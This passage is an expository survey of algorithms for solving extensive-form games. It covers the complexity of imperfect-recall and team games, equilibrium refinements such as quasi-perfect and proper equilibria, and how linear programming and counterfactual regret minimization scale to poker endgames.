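More generally, an absentminded player's expected payoff is a polynomial in his move probabilities. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) uses this fact to study how hard it is to find his best strategy. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends the analysis to several players and finds that computation remains hard without chance moves or when one player has perfect recall.

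Heuristics can still find good strategies in some cases. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) compares methods on 61 test problems. Regret matching, which favors moves that would have done better in earlier rounds, outperformed projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps in the direction of steepest improvement.

### Hard without forgetting

A player with perfect recall also faces an NP-hard problem if he is not allowed to randomize. Hansen and colleagues recount that Blair, Mutchler and van Lent proved this for games with chance moves, by a reduction from the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums.

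For example, consider a game in which chance draws one of four cards, numbered 3, 2, 2 and 1, with probabilities proportional to the numbers. Player 1 sees the card and puts it in the left or right box. Player 2 guesses the box without seeing anything, and player 1 wins 1 if she is wrong. Each of his pure strategies divides the cards between the boxes, and her best response is to guess the box with the larger sum. A pure strategy guarantees him 1/2 only if the sums are equal, as they are when he puts 3 and 1 in one box and both 2s in the other. For long lists of large numbers, deciding whether such a division exists is NP-hard. If he could toss a coin to choose the box, he would get 1/2 without any calculation.

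Without chance moves, an algorithm by Hansen and colleagues finds player 1's best pure strategy in time linear in the size of the tree. Against a fixed pure strategy, play follows a single path, so player 2 can plan her moves along it as well as if she saw everything. The algorithm therefore treats her as fully informed and works backward from the leaves. At each of player 1's information sets, it finds the worst result of each move over all the nodes in the set and chooses the move whose worst result is best.

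Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, work out the remaining combinations. In their results, "forgetful" players are never absentminded, and polynomial means solvable in polynomial time:

| Player 1 | No chance moves | Chance, opponent sees everything | Chance, opponent has perfect recall | Chance, opponent is forgetful |
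|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees everything | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Has perfect recall | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is forgetful | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

### A team is a player who forgets

Two bridge partners have the same goal but see different cards. If we treat them as one player, that player sees one partner's hand when making that partner's decisions but has forgotten it when making the other's. The combined player therefore has imperfect recall, even though neither partner forgets anything. Conversely, any forgetful player who is not absentminded can be modeled as a team with a separate member for each information set.

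Partners can use any mixed strategy if they agree on a joint plan before the game, perhaps by tossing a coin together, but only behavior strategies if each randomizes privately. In the guessing game, a secret agreement about when to lie raises the team's guaranteed payoff from −1/2 to 0.

Carminati and colleagues restore perfect recall by introducing an imaginary coordinator who knows only what every team member knows. The coordinator cannot see the private cards, so he issues a prescription, which specifies a move for every card the acting member might hold. The member makes the move prescribed for the card they actually hold. The coordinator then sees the move and rules out the cards for which he prescribed a different one. The game states he still considers possible form his belief. The members don't need to communicate during play, because they can choose the coordinator's strategy in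 advance and each work out his prescriptions alone.

In the guessing game, the coordinator doesn't know at first how the coin landed. He has four possible prescriptions: call the truth, call the opposite, always call heads, or always call tails. If he prescribes the truth and hears "heads", he knows the coin shows heads and prescribes guessing heads. If he prescribes "always call heads", he learns nothing from the call.

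Different histories can lead to the same belief, and only the belief matters from then on. The method therefore merges these histories, turning the coordinator's decision tree into a smaller graph. The new equations require the total weight flowing into a belief to equal the total weight of the prescriptions chosen there. Both the equations and the payoffs are linear, so the duality argument for zero-sum games again yields a single linear program.

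The size of this program depends on how much the members' information differs. Carminati and colleagues measure this by *k*, the largest number of information sets that, given what the whole team knows, could be the latest one for some member. If the tree has *N* nodes and no information set has more than *b* moves, a team's graph has at most *N*·(*b* + 1)ᵏ⁺¹ edges. For a team with perfect recall, the graph reduces to the sequence form after simple pruning. But two partners in Texas hold'em can each hold any of 1,326 pairs of cards, so *k* can be as large as 2,652, which makes the bound enormous.

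Carminati and colleagues solved the new representation with an iterative method and compared this approach with column generation. Like Wilson's algorithm, column generation starts with a few plans and adds best responses as needed. Two teammates play against one opponent in each of the games below. The times show how long each method took to reach a close approximation to equilibrium, and the belief-graph times include building the graph.

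| Game | Tree nodes | *k* | Edges in the team's graph | Belief graph | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 8 ranks | 8,401 | 16 | 15.6 million | 1.6 minutes | 0.3 seconds |
| Kuhn poker, 12 ranks | 33,001 | 24 | – | out of memory | 1.4 seconds |
| Liar's dice, 4-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | 13.7 million | 2.5 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| Leduc poker, up to 5 bets per round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 4.2 million | 43 seconds | over 6 hours |

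The belief graph was much faster on the two largest trees, where *k* is small, but it ran out of memory on a tree of only 33,001 nodes with *k* = 24.

### Forgetting on purpose

Despite these difficulties, poker programmers have often introduced forgetting deliberately. Full-size poker is too large to solve directly, so they solve an abstraction, a smaller game that treats similar hands as identical. Suppose an abstraction sorts hands into ten classes in each of four betting rounds. With perfect recall, a player in the last round must distinguish up to 10,000 combinations of past and present classes. If the player may forget the earlier classes, the programmer can use the same amount of computer memory to sort last-round hands into 10,000 classes instead of ten.

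Programmers want a strategy that works well in the original game, so they don't need an exact solution of the abstract one. They can run a standard iterative method on the abstraction, even without a guarantee that it converges, and test the result in full-size poker. In practice, abstractions with imperfect recall have outperformed those that preserve perfect recall.

If a player forgets only distinctions that make no difference to the rest of the game, the usual iterative method for poker still finds an approximate equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues introduced these games and called them well-formed. "Skewed" well-formed games relax the conditions, but *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016) points out that the requirements are still strict and can prevent programmers from making the abstraction small enough.

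A-loss recall is another restricted form, in which a player forgets only his own moves. In Balko's game, the player forgets whether he chose A or B, but if he draws a complete plan in advance, he can look up his choice in the plan. We can therefore split his second information set in two without changing what his mixed strategies can achieve. Kaneko and Kline call this operation inflation. Repeated inflation turns every game with A-loss recall into one with perfect recall, and we can then use the sequence form to find an equilibrium in mixed strategies in polynomial time.

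Inflation doesn't help in the guessing game. If player 1 plans to call heads whatever he sees, he can reach either node of the information set that follows that call, so he cannot infer from his plan how the coin landed. Even with A-loss recall, the players must be able to use mixed strategies. For two teams whose members randomize privately, Carminati and colleagues show that finding the max-min value is still Σ₂ᵖ-hard when the maximizing team has A-loss recall and there are no chance moves.

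## Is the equilibrium that the linear program finds a good one to play?

The linear program finds a strategy that earns at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. The strategy doesn't have to do any better than that, so a player who follows it may later lose whatever he gains from an opponent's mistake. Koller and Pfeffer noticed this problem in strategies computed by their Gala system. Suppose a player is sure of winning $1, and then the opponent blunders and lets him win $10,000 at once. The player can ignore the blunder, play on for the $1, and still be following an optimal strategy.

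### How an optimal strategy gives back a gift

Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees*, give an example with only two decisions. Player 2 either stops the game, for a payoff of 0, or passes the move to player 1, who then either takes 1 from her or declines and gets 0. The value is 0, because she can stop. Player 1's program is to

- maximize *v*₀
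- subject to *v*₀ ≤ *v*₁, where *v*₁ is the value of player 2's information set,
- *v*₁ ≤ 0 (in case she stops),
- *v*₁ ≤ *x*(take) (in case she passes).

The bound for stopping already holds *v*₁ at 0, so every *x*(take) between 0 and 1 is optimal. A solver may return a strategy that always declines.

Backward induction would avoid this error, but it does not work when information is hidden. Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, describe a game called Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles 52 cards. Player 1 can either end the game with no payment or offer player 2 $1,000 for guessing correctly whether the top card is the ace of spades. Miltersen and Sørensen solved the game with Gambit, a game theory program that uses the sequence form. In the solution, player 2 always guesses that the card is the ace of spades, which would be wrong 51 times in 52.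 The strategies still form an equilibrium because player 1 never makes the offer.

Bad moves can also occur in situations that arise in normal play. Miltersen and Sørensen added a single raise to three-card poker. In Gambit's solution, player 1 checks with the highest card, player 2 sometimes bets the lowest card as a bluff, and player 1 then only calls, although he knows he has won. Raising does not increase the value, because a sensible opponent would fold, but it carries no risk and would win more from an opponent who called by mistake.

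### Equilibria that allow for mistakes

Game theorists have defined several refinements, which are stricter kinds of equilibrium that rule out some or all of these errors:

- A subgame-perfect equilibrium is also an equilibrium in every subgame, which is a part of the tree that starts at a single node and does not cut through any information set. It requires player 1 to take the 1 in the first example. It has no effect in Guess-the-Ace, which has no subgame smaller than the whole game.
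- A sequential equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which players also hold beliefs about which node of an information set they have reached, and each move is best given those beliefs. The beliefs must be a limit of the ones that arise when players make every move with positive probability. This corrects the guess in Guess-the-Ace but does not require the raise in poker, because it ignores mistakes that the opponent may still make.
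- A normal-form perfect equilibrium, in a two-player game, is one in which neither strategy is weakly dominated. A strategy is weakly dominated if another does at least as well against everything and better against something. This requires the raise. An equilibrium can be sequential without being normal-form perfect, and the other way around.
- A quasi-perfect equilibrium, which van Damme introduced in 1984, is both sequential and normal-form perfect. Players choose well at every information set, allowing for rare past and future mistakes by the opponent but not for their own future mistakes.
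- An extensive-form perfect equilibrium, which Selten introduced in 1975, requires players to allow for their own future mistakes too. In some games, no equilibrium is both extensive-form perfect and quasi-perfect.

### Giving every sequence some weight

Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game*, changed the linear program so that it leads to a quasi-perfect equilibrium. They choose a small number ε and require each sequence to have a weight of at least ε to the power of its length, so a sequence of two moves needs at least ε². The minimum has to shrink with length because a sequence's weight is split among its continuations. If a sequence has weight ε and two moves can follow, the two longer sequences cannot both have weight ε, but they can both have weight ε² as long as ε is at most 1/2.

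In the first example, player 2 must now pass with probability at least ε. Player 1's expected payoff is the probability that she passes times the probability that he takes, so he takes with the highest probability allowed, 1 − ε, which approaches 1 as ε approaches 0.

For the general program, let the vectors *k* and *l* contain the minimum weights for player 1 and player 2. Player 2's program becomes:

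- minimize *e*ᵀ*u* − *k*ᵀ*s*
- subject to *E*ᵀ*u* − *Ay* ≥ *s*, *Fy* = *f*, *y* ≥ *l* and *s* ≥ 0.

The new vector *s* has an entry for each of player 1's sequences. In an optimal solution, this entry is the gap in the sequence's inequality, which is what player 1 loses per unit of weight he puts on that sequence. He has to put at least the corresponding entry of *k* on each sequence, so his best-response payoff falls by *k*ᵀ*s*. The matrices *A*, *E* and *F* do not change.

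The simplex method can solve this program without a numerical value for ε:

1. Treat ε as a symbol. Whenever the method has to compare two quantities, they are polynomials in ε, and the lowest power at which they differ decides. For example, 3ε counts as larger than 100ε², because it is larger whenever ε is below 0.03.
2. Divide the resulting weights to get the probability of each move as a ratio of two polynomials.
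3. Let ε approach 0 in these ratios.

The weights must be divided before taking the limit. Suppose *R* has weight ε and its continuations *RU* and *RV* have weights ε − ε² and ε². All three weights approach 0, so their limits do not determine how to play after *R*. But the probability of *U* after *R* is (ε − ε²)/ε = 1 − ε, which approaches 1. The method therefore specifies what a player should do at information sets that his own plan rules out, which an ordinary realization plan does not.

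### Why the limit is quasi-perfect

Let *h* be one of player 1's information sets in an equilibrium of the game with minimum weights. A continuation consists of one move at *h* and one at each of his later information sets that he may then reach. Suppose he plays every move in some continuation with probability greater than ε. The sequence leading to *h* has at least its minimum weight, and each further move multiplies the weight by more than ε. All the sequences in the continuation are therefore above their minimums, so he can shift a little weight from them to any other continuation.

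In equilibrium, no such shift can raise his payoff, so the continuation he is using must be a best response, from *h* onward, to an opponent who makes every possible move with positive probability. It therefore allows for both her past and her future mistakes. Player 1's own future mistakes do not count, because the only continuations compared are those he carries out without error. As ε approaches 0, only moves that belong to best continuations keep a positive probability.

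### Choosing a small enough number

The simplex method can take exponential time, so Miltersen and Sørensen get a polynomial-time algorithm by replacing the symbol ε with a number and using a polynomial-time solver. The number must be small enough that the same set of constraints determines the optimum for every smaller ε. Whether it is small enough depends on the signs of polynomials in ε with integer coefficients. If no coefficient exceeds *K* in absolute value, the term with the lowest power of ε determines the sign whenever ε is at most 1/(2*K*).

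This leads to the safe choice ε = ½ · *n*⁻ⁿ⁻¹ · *V*⁻²ⁿ⁻¹, where *n* is the number of equations and *V* is the largest coefficient in the program. With ten equations and coefficients no larger than 2, ε is about 2 · 10⁻¹⁸. The number of digits in ε grows polynomially, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time, but Miltersen and Sørensen call it "quite impractical".

### Mistakes in single moves

For an extensive-form perfect equilibrium, the minimum applies to the probability of each move. In the sequence form, this means *x*(σ*c*) ≥ ε·*x*(σ) for every sequence σ and every move *c* that can follow it. The two kinds of minimum can lead to different play.

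Suppose a lone player can choose a safe move with a payoff of 0, or a risky move followed by a second choice, where the payoff is 0 if he chooses right and −1,000 if he chooses wrong. If each move has a minimum probability of ε, he loses 1,000ε on average whenever he makes the risky move, so he makes it as rarely as possible. In the limit as ε goes to 0, he always plays safe. If the minimums apply to sequences instead, "risky, then wrong" has a minimum weight of ε² however often he takes the risk. His expected loss is then 1,000ε² whichever first move he favors, so he is indifferent between them.

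Extensive-form perfection can require a player to use a weakly dominated strategy, even though it seems more cautious than quasi-perfection. Mertens constructed a two-player voting game, not zero-sum, in which this happens in every extensive-form perfect equilibrium. Quasi-perfect equilibria never involve weakly dominated strategies. However, minimum probabilities for moves are a natural model for a robot that sometimes fails to carry out its intended action.

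They also make computation harder, because ε multiplies an unknown in the condition *x*(σ*c*) ≥ ε·*x*(σ) and so enters the constraint matrix, not just the constants. *Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium Computation in Two-Player Games* (Farina and Gatti, 2017) proves that a value of ε with polynomially many digits is small enough, so linear programming finds an extensive-form perfect equilibrium of a zero-sum game in polynomial time.

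The practical difficulty remained until 2018, when Farina, Gatti and Sandholm published *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games*, which avoids the tiny numbers. They start with a moderate ε, solve the program, and check whether the constraints that determine the optimum would still determine it for every smaller ε. If not, they halve ε and try again. They tested the method on versions of Leduc poker, a small game with two betting rounds and one shared card. The times below are averages over 50 runs.

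| | 3 card ranks | 5 card ranks | 9 card ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree nodes | 1,936 | 9,376 | 55,216 |
| Unrefined equilibrium | 0.06 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Quasi-perfect, symbolic ε | 36 minutes | over 6 hours | over 6 hours |
| Quasi-perfect, one tiny ε | 37 seconds | 28 minutes | over 6 hours |
| Quasi-perfect, halving ε | 2.4 seconds | 7 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Extensive-form perfect, one tiny ε | over 6 hours | over 6 hours | over 6 hours |
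| Extensive-form perfect, halving ε | 2.7 seconds | 61 seconds | 23 minutes |

With five ranks, the formula for quasi-perfect equilibria gives an ε of about 10⁻⁵⁸⁸³, while the halving method could stop at 1/2,560. The symbolic version was the slowest way to find a quasi-perfect equilibrium here, although Miltersen and Sørensen had expected it to be the practical one. Starting it from an ordinary equilibrium is hard, and each step has to compare polynomials.

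For larger games, *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2017) and *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm) use iterative methods, which find only approximate refinements.

### Costly mistakes should be rarer

Even a quasi-perfect strategy can fail to take full advantage of an opponent's mistake. In Matching Pennies on Christmas Morning, another game of Miltersen and Sørensen's, player 2 hides a penny heads up or tails up, and player 1 wins it if he guesses which side is up. Before he guesses, she may openly give him an extra penny. In one quasi-perfect equilibrium, he guesses at random if he gets no gift but always guesses heads if he does. After a gift, this guarantees him only one penny, whereas guessing at random would earn him one and a half on average, however she hid the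 coin.

Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) rules this out by requiring worse mistakes to be much rarer. If one plan is worse than another, its probability can be at most ε times the other's. Suppose player 1 always guessed heads after a gift. Giving the gift with the coin tails up would then be a smaller mistake for player 2 than giving it with the coin heads up, and therefore far more likely. But then player 1 would do better to guess tails, a contradiction that he can avoid only by guessing at random.

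In *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games*, Miltersen and Sørensen showed how to find proper equilibria efficiently from a payoff table. They then extended the method to game trees, using the sequence form:

1. Solve the usual program to find the value.
2. Use a second program to identify player 2's mistakes, which are the moves that player 1 can profit from while still guaranteeing the value.
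3. Keep the guarantee, and maximize the smallest profit that he makes from any of these mistakes.
4. Keep that profit as well, look for mistakes from which he can gain still more, and repeat until there are none.

In the Christmas morning game, the mistakes are the two ways of giving a gift. If player 1 guesses heads with probability *g* after a gift, he earns 1 + *g* against heads and 2 − *g* against tails. The smaller of these payoffs is largest when *g* = 1/2. The number of linear programs and the size of each are at most the size of the tree, so the method runs in polynomial time.

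The resulting equilibrium is called normal-form proper because its definition compares complete plans. One can also compare single moves while holding all other behavior fixed, including the player's own later mistakes, which gives extensive-form properness. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for this version. In the game with the risky choice, extensive-form properness requires the safe move, while normal-form properness allows either move.

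Polynomial-time algorithms now exist for all these refinements in two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall. In theory, refinement also adds little difficulty in general-sum games. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in a class for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. Farina and Gatti show that finding an extensive-form perfect equilibrium is also PPAD-complete, and Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, show the same for normal-form proper equilibria. The latter result depends on the tree structure, because finding a proper equilibrium is NP-hard when arbitrary linear constraints describe the players' strategies.

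### Does refinement win more?

In a zero-sum game, an unrefined optimal strategy earns at least the value of the game on average against every opponent. A refined strategy guarantees the same amount, so refinement can help only by winning more from opponents who make mistakes, and a strong player may not need it. Libratus, the program that beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, used no refinement.

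In 2014, Čermák, Bošanský and Lisý measured the gain in *Practical Performance of Refinements of Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games*. They used Leduc poker with six cards, a bidding card game called Goofspiel, and randomly generated games. The opponents were strategies taken from two iterative algorithms before they converged, and a model of human play in which mistakes that lose more are less likely. For each opponent, they also computed the best and worst results that any equilibrium strategy could achieve.

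The best and worst equilibrium strategies differed significantly. In Leduc poker, every refinement won more than the ordinary linear-programming solution against every opponent, and in most tests the refinements came close to the best equilibrium strategy. The choice of refinement mattered little. In Leduc poker, where each player antes 1, the refinements' average winnings differed by at most 0.03 against the model of human play, 0.008 against one of the algorithms, and 0.00006 against the other.

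The simplest refinement that Čermák and colleagues tested, which they concluded is good enough in practice, requires solving only two ordinary linear programs. The first finds the value of the game. The second finds, among the strategies that guarantee this value, one that earns the most against an opponent who moves at random. This strategy cannot be weakly dominated, because the random opponent makes every move with positive probability.

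Farina and colleagues object that the poker results come from small games and particular models of error, and that ruling out dominated strategies does not prevent irrational play in general. For example, in a variant of Guess-the-Ace, player 1 may give player 2 another $1,000 for no reason after the guess. Guessing the ace of spades is then no longer dominated, because player 1 might give the second gift only after that guess. A quasi-perfect equilibrium still rules out that guess.

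## How large a game can linear-programming solvers handle?

Linear-programming solvers have found exact equilibria of poker games with hundreds of millions of leaves, and of one game with billions of nodes, but only after researchers shrank the linear programs by a factor of 50 or more. Without this reduction, solvers tend to run out of memory at around a hundred million leaves.

### Poker by linear program

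Koller and Pfeffer's Gala system was the first practical test of the sequence form. It solved its linear programs with CPLEX, a commercial solver. For comparison, Koller and Pfeffer also converted the game trees to normal form. They tested a family of games that extended Kuhn's three-card poker to larger decks. With eight cards, the tree has 505 nodes and each player has 33 sequences, but the normal-form payoff table has 6,561 rows and 65,536 columns.

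The normal form became impractical on larger trees, while the sequence form handled trees of about 25,000 nodes. CPLEX solved the largest of these poker games in under ten seconds, and Gala spent most of its time generating the matrices. An inspection game, which models arms-control checks, took much longer at the same tree size, so running time depends on more than the number of nodes. *Better Automated Abstraction Techniques for Imperfect Information Games* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2007) reports that Koller and Pfeffer had solved poker games with 140,000 nodes by 1997.

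Two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes has about 10¹⁸ nodes. In 2003, *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker*, by Billings, Burch and colleagues, replaced it with several abstract games of about ten million nodes each. These games allowed three bets per player in each round instead of four, modeled at most three of the four rounds at once, and sorted each player's hands into six or seven classes. Probabilities of moving from one pair of classes to another replaced the cards. CPLEX typically solved the linear program for one of these games in less than a day, using up to 2 gigabytes of memory.

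The solutions were optimal for the abstract games but had no guarantee for real poker. Programs that used them still played far better than earlier ones. Gautam Rao, one of the most successful online players of the time, beat one of these programs by only about 0.05 small bets per hand over 7,000 hands, a margin too small to be statistically conclusive.

Gilpin and Sandholm used a similar approach for Texas hold'em in 2007, with 15 classes of hands in the first round, 225 in the second and 900 in the third. CPLEX needed six days and 70 gigabytes of memory to solve the resulting linear program.

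### Merging cards without losing anything

An abstraction makes a game smaller by merging situations, and it is lossless if every equilibrium of the smaller game yields an equilibrium of the original. For example, before any other cards appear, the ace of spades and the ace of hearts are equally good, so a player can treat them alike. In Texas hold'em, this reduces the 1,326 possible starting hands to 169.

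Gilpin and Sandholm's GameShrink algorithm finds such merges automatically. They used it to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a game with 3.1 billion nodes in which each player combines one private card with two shared cards. The sequence form of the full game gives a linear program with about 91 million rows and as many columns. GameShrink took less than a second to reduce this to 1.24 million of each, with about 50 million nonzero entries. CPLEX then needed 25 gigabytes of memory and seven days and 17 hours to solve the reduced program with an interior-point method.

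Merging hands that differ only by a swap of suits can shrink a game at most 24-fold, because there are 24 ways to rearrange four suits. GameShrink achieved a larger reduction because suits sometimes stop affecting the result. If the two shared cards in Rhode Island hold'em have different suits, for example, nobody can make a three-card flush. In Texas hold'em, lossless merging still leaves a linear program far too large to solve, so both Billings and colleagues and Gilpin and Sandholm had to merge hands that are similar but not equivalent.

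### Why memory runs out first

The payoff matrix has up to one nonzero entry per leaf, and card games have far more leaves than sequences. In a river endgame, the part of Texas hold'em played after the last shared card is dealt, each player can hold about a thousand different hands. The number of sequences grows with the number of hands, but the number of leaves grows with the number of pairs of hands. *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) studies one such endgame in which the players have 95,220 sequences between them and the payoff matrix has 58.7 million nonzero entries.

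A method designed for games can compute each matrix entry from the rules when it needs it. A standard linear-programming solver needs all the entries in advance, and an interior-point method needs still more space, because at each step it solves a system of equations that links any two constraints with an unknown in common. In the 20-card bluffing game, player 2's calling probability appears in 20 inequalities, one for each card player 1 might bet with. It therefore links all 20 to each other, and its 20 entries become a block of 400. Factoring the system can create further nonzero entries, which optimizers call fill-in. The simplex method usually needs less memory, because it factors a smaller matrix containing only the columns currently in use.

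*Computing Equilibria in Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (2026) shows how quickly the matrix can grow even in a game with simple rules. In these games, chance makes only some of each player's actions available, and the sequence form must list every possible subset. The paper reports that with 11 actions per player, the linear program had 13,313 variables and 127 million nonzero entries, and the commercial solver Gurobi took about 293 seconds to solve it. A twelfth action would more than quadruple the number of entries. Within a 360-second limit, an iterative method found good approximate solutions with 350 actions per player, though these were less precise than Gurobi's solution.

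### Compressing the payoff matrix

A matrix with many nonzero entries may still have a short description. Suppose each player holds one of 1,024 hands, ranked by strength, and a table has a 1 wherever player 1's hand wins. The ones fill a triangle of about 524,000 entries. Every hand in the top half beats every hand in the bottom half, so 262,144 of the ones form a square, which can be described by two lists of 512 ones, one for the rows and one for the columns. Two smaller triangles remain, and repeating the process on them until no ones are left takes 10,240 numbers in all.

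Zhang and Sandholm use this idea to write the payoff matrix as *A* = *Â* + *PQ*ᵀ, where *Â*, *P* and *Q* together have far fewer nonzero entries than *A*. Multiplying out *PQ*ᵀ would undo the saving, so they add unknowns *z* = *P*ᵀ*x* to the linear program and replace *A*ᵀ*x* with *Â*ᵀ*x* + *Qz*. This adds some variables and equations but does not change the program's solutions for *x*.

Finding the best such description is hard in general, so Zhang and Sandholm use a heuristic:

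1. Start with a column list that has a single 1 in a random position.
2. Choose the row list that cancels the most entries of the matrix when multiplied by the column list. For each position, this is the most common ratio between the matrix entries and the column list.
3. Hold the row list fixed, improve the column list in the same way, and alternate until nothing changes.
4. Subtract the product of the two lists from the matrix, and look for the next pair.

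On eight river endgames from Libratus's match against professionals, with a reduced choice of bet sizes, this compression cut the number of nonzero entries by a factor of 52 to 80. For the endgame with 58.7 million entries, compression took 145 seconds. Gurobi's simplex method then took 364 seconds and used 259 megabytes, compared with 2,904 seconds and 5.6 gigabytes for the original program. On the smallest endgame, compression saved memory but no time, because the heuristic took 68 seconds and solving the original program took only 81.

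The heuristic searches for patterns without using the rules of the game. *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games* (Farina and Sandholm, 2021) obtains better results by using the structure of poker directly. The betting tree is the same for every pair of hands. If someone folds, the payoff depends only on the bets. At a showdown, the winner gains the amount each player has put in, the loser loses that amount, and a tie gives both players zero. Two small betting matrices and a table of which hand beats which therefore determine the entire payoff matrix.

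Their better compression method also sorts the hands by strength. Each row of the win-lose table then differs from the row above in only a few places, so the method stores only the differences. The table below gives results for the same endgames with Libratus's full range of bet sizes, on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. The solving times do not include the time spent on compression.

| Endgame | Entries before | After the 2020 heuristic | After the 2021 method | Solving time: original | 2020 | 2021 |
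|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River 7 | 51 million | 1.7 million | 0.27 million | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes | 27 seconds |
| River 8 | 96 million | 4.2 million | 0.39 million | out of memory | numerical error | 2.7 minutes |
| River 4 | 221 million | 11 million | 0.78 million | – | – | 17 minutes |
| River 5 | 479 million | out of memory | 1.65 million | – | – | 2.6 hours |

The 2021 method compressed each matrix in less than a second, while the heuristic took 2.5 hours on River 4. Poker is the only practically important game that Farina and Sandholm know to have this structure. The heuristic works on any payoff matrix, but it did not compress the matrices of the battleship and bidding games that Zhang and Sandholm tried, because they were already sparse.

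### Leaving sequences out

Another way to save memory is to start with only a few sequences. In 2014 Bošanský, Kiekintveld, Lisý and Pěchouček published a sequence-form version of the double-oracle method. It solves a small restricted game, computes each player's best response in the full game, adds the sequences those responses use, and repeats. As in Wilson's algorithm, computing the best responses requires only a pass through the tree.

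Suppose the restricted bluffing game starts with player 1's honest plan and player 2's call. Player 2's best response to the honest plan is to fold, so the method adds that move. If she folds, player 1 should bet his queens, so the method adds that too. The linear program for this larger restricted game gives the familiar solution with value 1/3. Neither player now has a better response in the full game, so the solution is an equilibrium there too. The method never has to add checking with the ace.

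In deeper trees, the restricted game may reach a decision at which the player has no moves yet. The method puts a temporary leaf there, with a payoff that must not be too high for that player. Otherwise, the player might rely on a payoff that no real continuation provides, and the method could stall before reaching an equilibrium.

The savings depend on how many sequences the players need. In the 20-card bluffing game, player 1 must have a move for every card, so at least half of his 40 nonempty sequences must be included. The method saves more when early choices rule out most later decisions. A related technique, constraint generation, adds constraints as needed. Billings and colleagues expected it to make room for only one or two more classes of hands per player in their poker programs.

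One can also delete dominated actions before solving the game. Ganzfried (2025), in *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games*, calls an action dominated if the player could replace it with some mixture of the other actions at the same information set and never do worse, and sometimes do better. Checking with the ace in the bluffing game is an example.

The test has to compare the moves against every realization plan of the opponent. Ganzfried turns this into a linear program of manageable size with the same duality step used for the whole game. This works only at information sets after which the player never moves again, because otherwise the gain would also depend on the player's later choices.

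Ganzfried tried the method on a version of Texas hold'em in which player 1 bets everything or folds, and player 2 then calls or folds. Each player has 169 kinds of hand. With stacks of eight big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets), the test settled 85 of player 1's decisions and 96 of player 2's. With stacks of three big blinds, repeated deletion left two hands undecided for player 1 and one for player 2.

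We can infer little about large zero-sum games from these results, because a linear program can solve this game directly, while the test needs a separate program for each action. In Rhode Island hold'em, deleting dominated strategies after applying GameShrink removed only about 4% of the rows. Ganzfried expects deletion to help more in games with three or more players, where no single linear program finds an equilibrium. In one three-player game, an algorithm failed to solve the full game in 24 hours but finished in under three seconds with deletion.

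### Linear programs against iterative methods

Researchers had largely given up on linear programming for big games by the late 2000s and switched to iterative methods, above all counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which improves both players' strategies over many rounds. Zhang and Sandholm's experiments reopened the question. They compared Gurobi with the best of four CFR variants, written for games in general rather than for poker, with each program running on one processor core:

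| Game | Payoff entries | Simplex | Interior-point | CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 95,000 | 2.4 seconds | 0.24 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Battleship, 3-by-2 board, four shots | 1.2 million | over 30 minutes | 17 seconds | 24 hours (estimated) |
| Smuggler against sheriff | 2.0 million | 5 seconds | 67 seconds | 5 minutes |
| River endgame | 25 million | 54 seconds | over 30 minutes | 56 minutes |

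Gurobi used the compressed matrix for the two poker games. CFR only had to reach a small error, while the simplex method ran to machine precision. Neither Gurobi method was best in every case, so it makes sense to try both.

A CFR program written for poker did much better. It can use the ranking of hands to run about a thousand times faster. On the eight river endgames, Zhang and Sandholm ran it for as long as compression and the faster Gurobi method took together. The players could still gain a total of between 0.0002 and 0.0008 big blinds by switching to best responses, compared with less than 0.0000002 for the simplex solutions. On an endgame that began one round earlier, CFR was slightly more accurate than the interior-point method in the same time and used less than a tenth of the memory. The CFR program was tuned for that earlier round, and Zhang and Sandholm estimate that it ran about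 20 times slower than necessary on river endgames.

Such precision makes no practical difference in poker. Farina and Sandholm report that an average exploitability of 0.1% to 1% of the pot is generally good enough against top professionals. In an endgame with a pot of five big blinds, even the CFR result had an exploitability nearly fifty times smaller than 0.1% of the pot. Their CFR program, running on a laptop's graphics processor (GPU) with the compressed matrix, found a suitable strategy within five or six seconds on every endgame, including those that took Gurobi hours to solve exactly.

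General linear-programming solvers have moved to GPUs too. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes PDLP, a solver that repeatedly adjusts tentative solutions to the program and its dual, each in response to the other. It only multiplies the constraint matrix by vectors, which suits GPUs, and it avoids fill-in because it does not factor any matrices. *cuPDLPx* (2025) presents a faster version and tests it on standard collections of linear programs, though good results on those may not carry over to game trees.

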